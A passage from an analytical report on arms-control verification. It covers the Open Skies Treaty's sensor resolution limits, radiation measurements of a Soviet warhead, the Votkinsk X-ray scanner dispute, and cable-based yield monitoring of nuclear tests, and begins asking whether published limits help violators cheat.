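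Political changes made these compromises easier. In November 1990 the same governments signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. Before it took effect, the Soviet Union moved about 57,300 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces out of the area that the treaty's inspectors could visit. Open Skies flights could look for them in Siberia, which gave NATO a more urgent reason to want the flights. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. Dunay and colleagues credit the failed coup with breaking the deadlock, but the sensors and their resolution were still unsettled at Christmas, three months before the signing. As in the talks on intermediate-range missiles, political change in Moscow seems to have done at least as much as any refinement of the sensors to make the host more tolerant.

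### Recognising a tank but not its antenna

These are the limits in Article IV of the *Treaty On Open Skies* (1992):

| Sensor | Sharpest resolution allowed | Other restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Optical cameras | 30 cm | One panoramic, one vertical and two oblique cameras; up to 50 km to each side of the flight path |
| Video cameras | 30 cm | None specific to this type |
| Thermal infrared line scanner | 50 cm | One device |
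| Synthetic aperture radar | 3 m | One side of the aircraft at a time; a strip no wider than 25 km |

According to Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, the negotiators wanted analysts to be able to identify military vehicles, aircraft and infrastructure in general terms, but not to study technical details such as a tank's antenna. An intermediate resolution lets a neighbour see that forty tanks stand in a depot, which helps it judge whether an attack is coming, without revealing details of the tanks' communications equipment that would help an enemy fight them.

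This explains the rough size of the limit better than the exact figure. Negotiators in Vienna had already considered a resolution of 30 cm adequate for aerial inspection in 1984 and 1985, during talks on troop reductions. Dunay and colleagues cite a Swedish officer as their source for this. A familiar round number was probably also easier to agree on than one that experts would have had to calculate.

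The resolution limit had to be acceptable for the most secret laboratory as well as an ordinary barracks, because the treaty applies the same limit everywhere and closes no areas to observation. The Soviet Union had proposed letting hosts exclude areas on grounds of national security, but even its allies did not support this. The final text lets a visiting state plan a flight to observe any point on the host's territory. The host can ask for changes because of a hazard such as a firing range, but these cannot put any place permanently out of view.

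The limits also serve as a minimum standard when a host insists that visitors use its own aircraft, an arrangement known as the taxi option. The host could otherwise defeat the purpose of the flight by supplying a poor camera. Under the full rules, it must provide every type of sensor at the maximum permitted performance, with some leeway for radar. *Article-by-Article Analysis* gives preventing the use of poor sensors as one of two reasons for having performance limits. The other is to prevent any party from obtaining "overly intrusive data".

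### What 30 cm means

The treaty defines ground resolution as the minimum distance between two objects that an observer can distinguish as separate. In aerial photography, the usual test uses dark bars on a light background. The standard measure, ground resolved distance, is the width of one bar plus one gap. If analysts can just distinguish 30 cm bars separated by 30 cm gaps, the ground resolved distance is 60 cm.

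In June 1992, three months after the treaty was signed, the commission that oversees it had to choose how to measure resolution. Its Decision 3 counts only the width of the bar. A camera that just separates 30 cm bars therefore meets the limit exactly, although most specialists would say it resolves 60 cm. Dunay and colleagues report that many participants were disappointed that the pictures would be much coarser than they had expected. After talking to two former German advisers, they also suggest that the drafters may have intended the coarser standard from the start.

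The treaty's wording allows either reading, because the distance between two objects can mean the gap between their edges (30 cm here) or the distance between their centres (60 cm).

Digital images add another source of confusion because sellers of satellite images usually quote the pixel spacing, also called the ground sample distance, which is the width of ground that one pixel covers. To separate two bars, a camera needs at least one pixel on each bar and one on the gap, so 30 cm pixels give a ground resolved distance of 60 cm at best. The limit under Decision 3 is therefore roughly comparable to a pixel spacing of 30 cm. Spitzer describes the optical and infrared limits as ground sample distances, but many other descriptions of the treaty use "30 cm resolution" without specifying the measure.

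A tank is about 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide. At a ground resolved distance of 30 cm, an analyst could distinguish about 23 points along its length and 12 across its width. At 60 cm, those numbers fall to about 12 and 6. Dunay and colleagues confirm that this is still enough to tell a tank from a truck or a car, but it is much less detail than the first reading of the treaty would have given. A thin object such as an antenna may leave a faint line in the picture even when it is narrower than the resolution, so the limit is better at preventing analysts from studying an antenna than from noticing it.

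The treaty also gives two values for the radar limit and treats them as equivalent. American engineers measured how far the image of a single point spreads, which gave 3 metres. Russian engineers measured how far apart two reflectors had to be before the radar showed them separately, which gave 5 metres.

### Turning resolution into a flying height

A host cannot see how sharp a picture is while the camera is taking it, but it can check the aircraft's height. The smallest detail a camera can resolve grows in proportion to its distance from the ground. A camera that resolves 30 cm from 1,500 metres resolves 20 cm from 1,000 metres, so under a 30 cm limit it must not operate below 1,500 metres.

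The minimum height differs for each camera, and the parties find it by flying over a painted target. The target has 19 pairs of black bars on a white background. The widest are 50 cm across, and each pair is about 11 per cent narrower than the one before, down to 6.25 cm. Ten inspectors from different countries examine the negatives and identify the narrowest pair they can still separate. The team discards the highest and lowest answers and averages the other eight. There is good reason to use ten inspectors, because misjudging by one pair changes the calculated height by about 12 per cent.

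The team takes at least five pictures and calculates

minimum height = average of H × (30 / L) × (0.4 / K)^0.45.

H is the height of the aircraft when it took the picture, and L is the width in centimetres of the narrowest bars that the inspectors could tell apart. K measures the contrast between a large white panel and a large black one. If the white panel appears C times as bright as the black one, K is (C − 1)/(C + 1). At the agreed standard of K = 0.4, the white panel appears about 2.3 times as bright as the black one.

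Suppose an aircraft at 1,500 metres photographs the target, the inspectors can separate bars of 25 cm, and K is 0.5. Without a correction for contrast, the minimum height would be 1,500 × 30/25, or 1,800 metres. But the strong contrast made the bars easier to separate, and under the agreed conditions the camera's resolution would be slightly coarser than 25 cm. Correcting for this lowers the minimum to about 1,630 metres.

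Haze affects image sharpness, and air pressure gives only an approximate measure of the aircraft's height. The parties therefore agreed to tolerate a resolution between 25 and 35 cm instead of holding flights to the exact limit in the treaty. That range amounts to a margin of about 17 per cent in height either way.

A minimum height can also prevent the aircraft from flying beneath low clouds. In test flights, the lowest practical height was 800 to 1,000 metres. A state that wants to fly lower needs a lower-resolution camera, so some aircraft carry different camera arrangements for different heights. Sweden's, for example, could take vertical photographs from as low as about 1,000 metres or as high as about 5,200. A US Air Force paper, *When better resolution is not good* (1996), describes how engineers worked hard to match the treaty's figures exactly under changing conditions, whereas they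 would normally have tried to make the picture as sharp as possible.

### How the host checks the sensors

The parties must certify each type of aircraft and its sensors before it can begin observation flights, and every party has the right to take part in the certification. Before a mission, the host can inspect the aircraft and ask for a demonstration flight over a target near the airfield. The crew cannot secretly switch on the sensors on the way to the host country, because they are blocked by covers or locking devices that can only be removed from outside the aircraft.

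The visiting team submits its route and heights at least 24 hours before the observation flight. If it brings its own aircraft, the host usually sends two monitors and an interpreter, plus one monitor for each sensor control station. If bad weather forces the aircraft below the minimum height for a sensor, the host can forbid the team to use that sensor. The aircraft may not circle over one place or carry equipment for intercepting radio signals, and it may not transmit its images during the flight.

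Afterwards, both sides watch the film being sealed in containers, and the side that does not develop it can send officials to observe the processing. The visitor keeps the original negative and the host receives a copy, or each takes one of two originals. Any other member can also request a copy, so neither side can easily alter a picture unnoticed.

These procedures give a host the demonstrable control over a sensor that Vaynman argues it needs. An official doesn't have to take the visitors' word about their camera, because inspectors from several countries have tested it, she can see how high the aircraft is flying, and she will receive the same pictures. The parties also had plenty of time to practise, because Russia, Belarus and Ukraine were slow to ratify the treaty. Members carried out some 350 test missions between its signing in 1992 and its entry into force in January 2002.

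The 24-hour delay also protects secrets, because the host can warn sensitive sites to cover equipment or move it indoors. The host can hide violations the same way, which is a problem with published limits in general.

### What analysts could identify

In *The Open Skies Treaty*, Heric, Lucas and Devine (1996) tested how the usefulness of aerial images depends on their resolution. They began with 1986 images of an American air base in Louisiana that showed bombers, tankers and attack aircraft on the ground. One set came from an electronic scanner with a resolution of 2.5 metres, and they averaged neighbouring pixels to make coarser versions, down to 30 metres. They also had aerial photographs with a resolution better than 30 cm, and separate thermal and radar images. Experienced analysts viewed each set from coarsest to sharpest and described what they could learn for Open Skies purposes.

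| Images | What analysts could identify |
|---|---|
| Photographs at 30 cm | Types of aircraft, vehicles and equipment; people at work; paint schemes; minor structural details |
| Thermal images at 3 m | Types of aircraft; whether equipment was running; how much fuel was in aircraft and tanks; heat in cooling ponds |
| Radar images at about 5 m | Airfields; whether small aircraft were present; rough aircraft size; small ships and their wakes |

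The images began to be useful for studying particular objects at a resolution of about 10 metres, and their value rose steeply as the resolution improved to 30 cm. This supports the idea that a resolution limit controls what analysts learn.

The study is less helpful for deciding where to set the limit. It has no optical images with resolutions between 2.5 metres and 30 cm, the range in which analysts begin to distinguish one kind of vehicle from another, so it would have missed any sharp improvement at 60 cm or 1 metre. The analysts' judgments were also qualitative, with no count of mistakes, and seeing the coarse images first may have helped them interpret the sharper ones.

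The photographs were probably sharper than real Open Skies images, too. If their resolution was measured in the usual photographic way, they showed at least twice as much detail in each direction as Decision 3 allows. That may explain why the analysts could see minor structural details, which the limit was supposed to hide. The thermal test, by contrast, used images at 3 metres, while the treaty permits 50 cm, so it probably understates what an Open Skies aircraft could learn from heat.

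Heric and colleagues also point out that a low-flying aircraft with an oblique camera can see through open hangar doors and under roofs, while a satellite looking straight down cannot. They worried that foreign governments would use this for industrial espionage, and that images might spread beyond the treaty's members. A resolution limit does little to stop images from spreading, and it does little to prevent espionage because a coarse image of a hangar's interior may reveal more than a sharp image of its roof.

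### Digital cameras and later processing

The original treaty required black-and-white film for optical cameras. Manufacturers began to replace film with digital sensors around 2000, and the treaty's members spent several years developing ways to test them. In May 2010 the members agreed on rules for digital cameras with up to five channels (red, green, blue, near infrared and a general black-and-white channel). In 2014 Russia, which had resisted electronic sensors in 1992, became the first member to have a digital system certified.

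A digital camera must respect the same 30 cm limit, but an image can reveal more at the same resolution. Near-infrared light can distinguish living leaves from green paint, so it may expose camouflage that a black-and-white photograph would miss. Software can sharpen a blurred image, although the data-processing inequality limits what it can recover. Dunay and colleagues print a video image of the German test target before and after processing, and the last pair of bars that the camera resolved is easy to recognise in the processed version. Software can also combine overlapping pictures, which together contain more information than any one of them. A test in which people examine individual negatives through a magnifier may therefore underestimate what an intelligence agency can extract.

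In 2016 Vincent Stewart, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a congressional committee that the amount of data collected and the ability to process it later would help Russia gather intelligence on American bases and infrastructure. It is hard to judge from public evidence how much the digital cameras added to what Russia already knew from its satellites. His objection would be stronger if someone had shown that processing Open Skies images gives an effective resolution of, say, 15 cm.

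The dispute continued in September 2018, when the United States was the only party that at first declined to certify a new Russian aircraft and its digital cameras. Spitzer reports that it agreed about a week later and did not make its reasons public. Congress had approved money for two new American Open Skies aircraft but barred the government from spending it that year unless the president certified that he had taken countermeasures against Russian violations. It also tried to stop American representatives from approving new infrared or radar sensors until Russia fully complied with the treaty.

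### Competition from commercial satellites

When they signed the treaty, most parties could not buy detailed images of each other's territory. The best commercial satellite images had a pixel spacing of 60 cm by 2004 and 30 cm by 2018. Critics could reasonably ask why governments should maintain ageing aircraft to take pictures they could order from a company.

Spitzer answers partly by pointing out that an aircraft can fly beneath clouds and choose its route, and that commercial thermal satellites had a resolution of several tens of metres, far coarser than the 50 cm the treaty permits. The thermal advantage remained mostly theoretical. Governments could have used thermal sensors routinely from 2006, but in 2018 Germany was still preparing an aircraft with a thermal camera, which would resolve only 85 cm from 1,500 metres. For radar, the complaint was justified early on. In 2004 Germany's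 national aerospace research centre was already developing a commercial radar satellite with a resolution of 1 metre, three times as sharp as the treaty allows.

The stronger reply is that Open Skies images are easier to trust than satellite images published by one government, which may have altered them or be suspected of doing so. Officials from both the observing and observed countries were on the Open Skies aircraft and had the right to watch the images being processed, and every member can ask for a copy. States without reconnaissance satellites, such as Poland, Finland and the Baltic countries, could use the same evidence as the great powers. After fighting began in eastern Ukraine in 2014, Western states flew about twenty missions over the Russian side of the border between April and July.

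This argument is weaker for the United States, which has excellent satellites and gains less from the pictures than its allies do. In 2017 it flew 16 missions over Russia and Belarus, while Russia flew 42 over NATO countries, including seven over the United States. An American official who cared only about intelligence might conclude that Russia benefited more from the treaty, but one who cared about the allies' access and about contact with Russian officers might disagree.

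Better satellites also weaken the case for keeping the limit where it was. If anyone can buy a picture at 30 cm, the limit protects the host only by hiding details smaller than that. The members could have allowed sharper sensors without formally amending the treaty, but the change needed consensus, so each of the 34 governments had a veto.

### The American and Russian withdrawals

The most damaging disagreements were about access. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 km. It also refused to allow flights within 10 km of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which it recognises as independent states but the other members regard as part of Georgia. Georgia responded by refusing Russian flights, so no official missions took place anywhere in 2018.

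The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 22 May 2020 and left on 22 November, after the required six months' notice. It cited the restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and Russia's refusal of a flight over a large military exercise in 2019. It also accused Russia of using Open Skies images to help plan attacks on American and European infrastructure. Russia left on 18 December 2021. It argued that the American departure had upset the balance of the treaty, and complained that the remaining NATO members would not guarantee to keep images of Russia from the United States.

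The treaty stayed in force among the other members but lost most of its practical value. NATO countries had already agreed not to fly over each other and had used most of their flights to observe Russia and Belarus. Both sides complained mainly about where aircraft could fly and who would receive the pictures, neither of which the 30 cm resolution limit addressed.

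## How were instruments limited near nuclear weapons and nuclear tests?

A coarse aerial photograph can show a tank while hiding its antenna, as the Open Skies negotiators wanted. A nuclear warhead is harder to inspect because the radiation that shows a missile is nuclear comes from plutonium and uranium whose weight, shape and arrangement are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. In the last years of the Cold War, American and Soviet officials had to limit radiation detectors, an X-ray scanner at a missile plant, and cables buried beside nuclear explosions.

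### A warhead on a Soviet cruiser

In the late 1980s, disagreement over nuclear cruise missiles on ships was holding up the strategic arms talks. The missiles are small, and the nuclear and conventional versions often look identical. One idea was to find the warheads by their radiation. On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tried this in the Black Sea near Yalta. The Soviet navy provided the cruiser *Slava* and said it carried one nuclear warhead, on a missile in a starboard launch tube. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had organised the visit with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Neither government had ever knowingly let outsiders bring a high-resolution gamma detector so close to one of its warheads.

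Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own fixed energies. A detector's energy resolution is the width of the peak it records for gamma rays of a single energy. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports that the Americans used a germanium crystal with a resolution of about 2 kiloelectronvolts (keV) at 1,000 keV. Sodium iodide crystals, a common alternative, give peaks more than ten times as wide. The *Slava* spectrum had plutonium-239 peaks at 375, 380, 383, 393, 414 and 423 keV. The germanium detector could separate these, but a sodium iodide detector would have merged most of them into a broad hump.

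The team held the detector on the launch tube, 73 cm from the centre of the missile, for about 24 minutes. It counted 393 gamma rays a second, compared with 36 on a neighbouring empty tube and 11 on the deck about 30 metres away. The spectrum had clear peaks from uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons.

Good energy resolution also made the warhead easier to find from further away. A ten-minute count of all gamma rays could have revealed the warhead from only 2 to 5 metres, because the natural background on the ship varied by about a factor of two over 30 metres. A larger detector or a longer count could not have increased this distance. If the background had been uniform, the distance would have been 13 to 20 metres. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are so rare in ordinary materials that their peaks stand out against any background. Fetter and colleagues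 estimated that a ten-minute measurement would detect either isotope from 4 metres above the tube. It could have detected the plutonium from 12 metres in front of the tube, where the lid blocked less radiation, but the uranium from only 1.5 metres to the side.

The Soviet scientists brought several instruments, including a helicopter carrying about 2.5 square metres of neutron detectors, nearly a thousand times the area of the germanium crystal's face. The larger area helps because radiation thins out with distance. A warhead containing a few kilograms of plutonium might plausibly emit 400,000 neutrons a second. At 50 metres, about 32 of these would cross the helicopter's detectors each second, ignoring absorption by the ship and the air. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990), in *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*, estimate that neutron or gamma counters can detect an ordinary unshielded warhead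 from tens of metres away.

The germanium detector could establish that a particular tube contained weapon materials, but only from a few metres away. The neutron detectors were suited to searching a whole ship from the air. They could indicate that something on board emitted neutrons, but without identifying the isotope or revealing much about the warhead's construction.

### What the gamma spectrum revealed

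Fetter and colleagues tried to work out the warhead's design from their own measurements. The rate at which the detector counts gamma rays of one energy is

count rate = S × M × G × F × E × A.

S is the number of those rays that a gram of the isotope emits each second, and M is the isotope's mass. G is the fraction that escapes from the isotope, and F is the fraction of those that then get through everything else without scattering. A is the fraction that heads towards the detector, which was about 1 in 2,000 at 73 cm. E is the fraction of arriving rays that the detector fully absorbs.

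Dense material stops low-energy gamma rays more easily than high-energy ones. If the low-energy peaks of plutonium are weak compared with its high-energy peaks, there must be a lot of material in the way. The team had plutonium peaks at 14 energies. They modelled the plutonium as a hollow sphere surrounded by explosive, iron and uranium, and adjusted the dimensions to match the peaks. Many combinations matched acceptably:

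| Property | Range that fitted the data |
|---|---|
| Mass of plutonium | 3 to 6 kg |
| Radius of the plutonium shell | 5.4 to 8.0 cm |
| Thickness of explosive | 3 to 10 cm |
| Thickness of iron, including the launch tube | 6 to 8 cm |
| Thickness of uranium | 0.1 to 0.4 cm |

The ranges are wide because one change can compensate for another. More plutonium behind more iron, for example, may produce the same peaks as less plutonium behind less iron. The team concluded that such measurements could not reveal sensitive design information, as long as inspectors measured from only a few positions and for less than an hour.

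This conclusion was reasonable for exact dimensions, but the spectrum did contain some information about the design. A model with a uranium shell directly around the plutonium fitted the data badly, which counts against one known type of bomb core. The team estimated that plutonium-239 made up about 96 per cent of the plutonium. They also found signs of uranium-232, which does not occur in nature but forms in reactors, so the Soviet Union must have made the bomb uranium partly from reprocessed reactor fuel. An inspector does not need these details to establish that a missile is nuclear. A foreign weapons laboratory could have learned more than Fetter and colleagues did, because its experience would let it rule out combinations that fit the spectrum but would not make a working bomb.

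One proposal for protecting a warhead was to build a detector that would record only narrow bands of energy, for example around 186, 414, 769 and 2,614 keV. This would remove most of the spectrum, but not all of the collateral information. The peaks at 414 and 769 keV both come from plutonium, so their ratio still depends on the material around the plutonium. The strongest sign of uranium-232 is at 2,614 keV. To protect these details as well, the device would have to withhold the counts and report only whether they passed a test.

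### Why the treaties settled for counting neutrons

A neutron counter collects much less information than a gamma spectrometer. Weapon plutonium contains a few per cent plutonium-240, whose atoms sometimes split spontaneously and release neutrons. In a typical counter, plastic slows the neutrons and tubes of helium-3 gas capture them. The slowing removes nearly all information about their original energy, so the inspector receives little more than a neutron count.

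Inspectors used neutron counters under two treaties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20, a missile with three warheads, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one. At bases where the Soviets had replaced SS-20s with SS-25s, inspectors had to check that a closed canister held an SS-25. Under START, the strategic arms treaty of 1991, inspectors could check that an object the Soviets or Americans had declared non-nuclear emitted no more neutrons than its surroundings.

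An invented example shows why a neutron count was enough for INF. Suppose a detector registers 1,000 neutrons a minute beside an SS-25 and 3,000 beside an SS-20. Random fluctuation gives the smaller count a standard deviation of about 32. Even if differences in the missiles and in the detector's position raise the standard deviation to 300, the two averages are more than six standard deviations apart. Better energy resolution would add almost nothing to the chance of detection, but it would reveal the isotopes and some evidence of the design.

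This is probably the main reason both treaties relied on counting neutrons, although practical considerations also favoured it. The germanium detector had to be cooled with liquid nitrogen, and the two governments would have had to agree on what a hostile expert could learn from its spectrum. They could agree much more easily on what a neutron counter would reveal.

However, the counter could miss a warhead made only with highly enriched uranium, because such a warhead emits few neutrons. *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* points out that high-energy X-rays can reveal the dense core of any type of warhead, but can also image whatever else is inside.

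### The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk

The Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25. Missiles left the plant by rail in closed canisters. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, and the SS-20 was smaller, so it could in principle have left the plant in an SS-25 canister. American inspectors who continuously monitored the factory gate could measure a canister by hand, but the measurements would not prove which missile was inside.

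The Americans therefore built CargoScan, an X-ray scanner that would image the missile while it was still in its railcar. The scanner was meant to determine whether the second stage of an SS-20 was leaving the plant, according to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists website. The second stages differed more than the first stages, so the inspectors did not need an image of the warhead or the guidance system.

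The inspectors did not need a very sharp image either. As with the gauge in the earlier invented example, an error as large as a quarter of the difference in size would still let them detect 99 per cent of violations. Seeing the shape of the fuel or small flaws in it would require a much finer image. Engineers who tested a different scanner on mock-ups measured rocket motors inside a canister and a railcar at low resolution. They noted that they could have designed the system for much higher resolution if needed. Because the low resolution was a choice, the host had to be able to check that the inspectors kept to it.

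The INF Treaty entered into force in June 1988, but the two governments did not sign a memorandum authorising the equipment and inspection procedures until December 1989. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in June 1989 that Americans involved in the inspections had begun to think that their government sometimes resorted to technological "overkill" and that complicated instruments were causing delays. The Soviets had laid the X-ray scanner's foundation, built a railway spur and put up a shielding wall. Technicians installed the X-ray source in January 1990.

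In late February, Soviet officials objected to storing images on magnetic tape and raised concerns about joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American commander at the site, Roy Peterson, answered that the treaty and the memorandum already authorised what he was doing. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The inspectors measured it by hand and Peterson asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused because they had not agreed that the scanner was ready for use. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in an American building, under constant observation, while their governments discussed the problem.

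On the evening of 9 March, the Soviets announced that they were taking the railcar away. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and asked to see inside the canister, which the Soviets then opened. Two more railcars with missiles left the same day after manual inspection, again without a scan.

James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze. The *Los Angeles Times* (1990) described the dispute as narrow and technical, but said it had led to what was believed to be the highest-level complaint so far about the treaty. Baker's protest suggested that the administration feared critics would use the episode against other arms agreements due to be signed that year.

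Experts from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns. The scanner was working by the end of March. According to the official history, the changes did not reduce what the scanner could do under the memorandum. If that is right, the Soviets gained better control over how the Americans used the scanner and its data without making it less capable.

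It is hard to tell from this how much the Soviets feared exposure. Their objection to magnetic tape fits such a fear, because the Americans could study a stored image for years. So does their willingness to open a canister, since an inspector who looks inside sees the outside of the missile and takes away no X-ray image. But X-raying a missile full of solid fuel was also a reasonable safety concern, and the official history gives the American side. The inspectors managed without the scanner for almost two years, until March 1990, although Washington had always called it critical.

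### Measuring a nuclear test with a cable

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests of more than 150 kilotons. To check compliance, a monitoring state has to estimate an explosion's yield, the energy it released. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) describes three ways to do so.

Radiochemists can analyse the products of the nuclear reactions, but they need access to the test site and may need to know something about the bomb's design. Their results can reveal how well the bomb performed, so negotiators usually did not consider radiochemistry. Seismologists can work from as far away as another continent, measuring the waves that the explosion sends through the earth. Hydrodynamic methods are between the two in intrusiveness. They measure the shock wave close to the explosion, where the pressure is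 still high enough to make the rock behave like a fluid.

The American version, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole beside the bomb. When the shock wave reaches the cable, it crushes it and causes a short circuit. A recorder on the surface sends pulses down the cable and times their echoes from the crushed point. As the shock wave spreads upwards, it crushes more of the cable and the echoes return sooner. If the cable is 11 metres to the side of the bomb and the crushed point is z metres above the bomb's level, the shock wave has travelled

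R = √(11² + z²) metres.

At z = 20, R is about 23 metres. The recorder repeats the measurement many times in a few thousandths of a second to show how fast the wave is moving.

A larger explosion drives a faster wave. In Lamb's simplified model its speed is

D = A × [1 + (Rₜ/R)^1.5],

where A depends on the rock and Rₜ is a distance that grows with the cube root of the yield. In granite, A is 2.8 km a second and Rₜ is 20 metres for a 150-kiloton explosion. At 11 metres from the bomb, the wave would be moving at about 9.7 km a second. For 300 kilotons, Rₜ would be about 25 metres and the speed 12.5 km a second. At 100 metres, the two speeds would differ by only about 3 per cent. An instrument that relies on this difference therefore has to be close to the bomb.

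Rₜ also depends on the rock. For 150 kilotons, it is 37 metres in wet tuff, a softer volcanic rock, almost double the figure for granite. The monitoring state needs rock samples and measurements of the holes to interpret the cable data correctly, so this method requires more access than installing the cable alone.

### Was the cable worth the intrusion?

The Reagan administration argued that distant seismographs were not accurate enough. The State Department gave their uncertainty as a factor of two at 95 per cent confidence. A test at the 150-kiloton limit could therefore produce an estimate from 75 to 300 kilotons, and one estimate in twenty would fall outside that range. According to Lamb, newer studies gave a factor of 1.5 or 1.6, or 1.3 if seismologists could calibrate their instruments for the Soviet test site. American officials usually claimed an error of about 30 per cent for CORRTEX,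 which is also roughly a factor of 1.3.

The table below applies the earlier detection formula to these uncertainties, with the bell curves drawn on a logarithmic scale. It assumes the monitoring state accepts a 5 per cent chance of falsely accusing a host that tests at exactly 150 kilotons.

| Uncertainty at 95% confidence | Chance of detecting one 200-kiloton test | Chance of detecting one 300-kiloton test |
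|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 20% | 62% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 40% | 96% |
| Factor of 1.3 | 69% | over 99% |

Better accuracy would have helped most in detecting small violations. But if calibration brought seismographs to an uncertainty factor of 1.3, cables were not clearly more accurate. Lamb also rejected claims in congressional hearings that the cable method was "direct" and therefore free of bias. Both methods infer the yield from a signal that has passed through rock, so errors about the rock affect both.

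Some cables were still worth using because a reliable yield for one explosion helps seismologists interpret the waves from others at the same site. A few intrusive measurements can therefore improve many made from a distance. In 1988 each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits these joint experiments with leading to the treaty's ratification in December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed.

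A new protocol, included in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), made the permitted intrusion depend on the size of the planned test:

- Above 35 kilotons, the monitoring state could inspect the site, take rock samples and check the hole.
- Above 50 kilotons, it could use cables, seismographs inside the host country, or both. It could carry out the separate site inspection only if it did not use cables.

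A host could not avoid cables altogether by keeping most tests below 50 kilotons. If it held fewer than two tests above that size in any of the first five years, the other state could still use cables on two of its largest tests. From the sixth year, the other state was entitled to at least one such measurement a year.

### Blocking signals from the bomb

The host drilled the hole for the cable 11 metres from the one containing the bomb, with a tolerance of 3 metres for vertical holes. At that distance the cable could pick up both the shock wave and the electromagnetic pulse produced by the explosion's intense burst of gamma rays. The pulse's strength from moment to moment depends on how the nuclear reactions develop, so a detailed recording could help a foreign laboratory study the bomb's design. Nuclear states try to record the first instants of their own explosions, and Lamb reports that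 American tests used between about 50 and 250 diagnostic pipes and cables.

The signal that could reveal the weapon's design arrives much earlier than the signal used to measure yield. The nuclear charge heats to ten million degrees within about a microsecond, and the electromagnetic pulse reaches a cable 11 metres away almost at once. In Lamb's model, the shock wave from a 150-kiloton explosion in granite takes about 500 microseconds to cover the same distance. An electrical switch can therefore block the pulse and reconnect the cable before the shock wave arrives.

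The protocol calls this switch an anti-intrusiveness device. It had to interrupt every signal "unrelated to hydrodynamic yield measurements" without interfering with the data the visitors needed. The host supplied it, from types both governments had approved, and the visitors installed it in each cable between the hole and their recording station. Once everyone had left the area before the test, only the host could trigger it.

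A dishonest host could have spoiled the measurement by keeping the cable disconnected too long, so the protocol placed equipment in the visitors' recording station to time the interruption. Before the final rehearsal, both sides could test the switch, but neither could touch it without the other watching.

The visitors also needed to know exactly when the bomb exploded. A second device, the trigger conditioner, generated a timing signal from the electromagnetic pulse in one or two cables. The visitors could use this signal to time the pulse without receiving a recording of its shape. The host could monitor and record the signal.

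The host could examine the rest of the equipment too, and reject any component it considered intrusive. The visitors could bring two identical sets of recording equipment. The host chose one for the test and took the other away for up to 30 days to inspect. If the visitors had tampered with only one set, the host had an even chance of choosing that one for inspection. The host mixed the two sets of cables at random before choosing, and could cut off and keep up to 150 metres for examination.

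After the test, officials from both countries recovered the recordings together. The visitors made two copies, and the host chose one. The visitors kept the second copy but no other data from the test. The host could then inspect the equipment used for the test for 30 days. Under the protocol, erasing the equipment's memory did not count as damaging it.

These arrangements gave the host unusually strong demonstrable control, but they were little used. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, before the treaty entered into force, so the United States never measured a Soviet test under the new protocol. The 1988 experiments are better evidence that the two governments could cooperate on such measurements than that the switches would have withstood years of attempts to defeat them.

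### Physics, geometry and bargaining

The test cable was the easiest instrument to limit, because the pulse and the shock wave arrive at different times, so the host could block the pulse completely without making the yield estimate less accurate. A gamma spectrum cannot be separated as cleanly, because the plutonium peaks that identify a warhead also depend on what surrounds it. Neutron detectors reported only a count, which protected the design well but made warheads without plutonium harder to find.

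At Votkinsk, the limit depended mainly on the missiles' geometry. A coarse image was enough because the stages differed in size, but it would not have been enough if the Soviets had designed a banned missile with the same second stage as the SS-25. Inspectors would then have needed a sharper image or a view of another part, either of which might have revealed more than the Soviets would accept.

Bargaining had the most influence on the yield thresholds. There is no physical reason to require cables above 50 kilotons and forbid them at 49, and a lower threshold would have exposed more of each side's tests to measurement. The choice of neutron counters also involved some bargaining, because engineers could instead have built a gamma detector restricted to a few energies.

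Even where physics or geometry made it possible to limit an instrument, the two governments still had to agree on who would control the instruments and the data. The Votkinsk dispute was partly about tapes and procedures, and much of the test-ban protocol covers inspecting and sealing equipment and copying its recordings. A switch that could block a secret signal helped the host only if the host could trigger it, and the visitors could accept it only if they could check when it had reconnected the cable.

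## Does a published limit show a violator how to cheat?

Each host knew from the 1990 protocol on nuclear tests which explosions the other side could measure with cables and how the switch on those cables would work. A host could have used this information to cheat. Negotiators cannot keep a limit secret from the host, because the host has to check that the monitoring state respects it.

Critics of capability limits can put their case as an argument with five premises:

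1. A capability limit leaves a blind spot, a class of violations that the sensor cannot register.
2. The host knows where the blind spot is.
3. The host can carry out a violation that fits inside it.
4. Nothing else available to the monitoring state would reveal that violation.
5. In that form, the violation still brings the host more than it costs.

Therefore the host can cheat, profit from it and stay hidden.

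The conclusion follows if all five premises are true. Almost any limited sensor has a blind spot that the host knows about. The disputed premises are that a useful violation would fit inside the blind spot, that nothing else would reveal the violation, and that it would still be worth the trouble.

### How violations escape a limited sensor

A violation can escape in several ways, and they differ in how much it helps to take more measurements with the same sensor.

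| Why the sensor misses it | Example | Do more measurements help? |
|---|---|---|
| It is too small | A nuclear test too weak for distant seismographs to pick out | Sometimes, if the signal is weak but not absent |
| It is of an unlisted kind | A nerve agent missing from a chemical analyser's library | No |
| It is outside the field of view | Equipment that the host moves indoors before an announced flight | Only at other places or times |
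| It is within the permitted error | A 180-kiloton test under a 150-kiloton limit | Yes, if the errors are independent |

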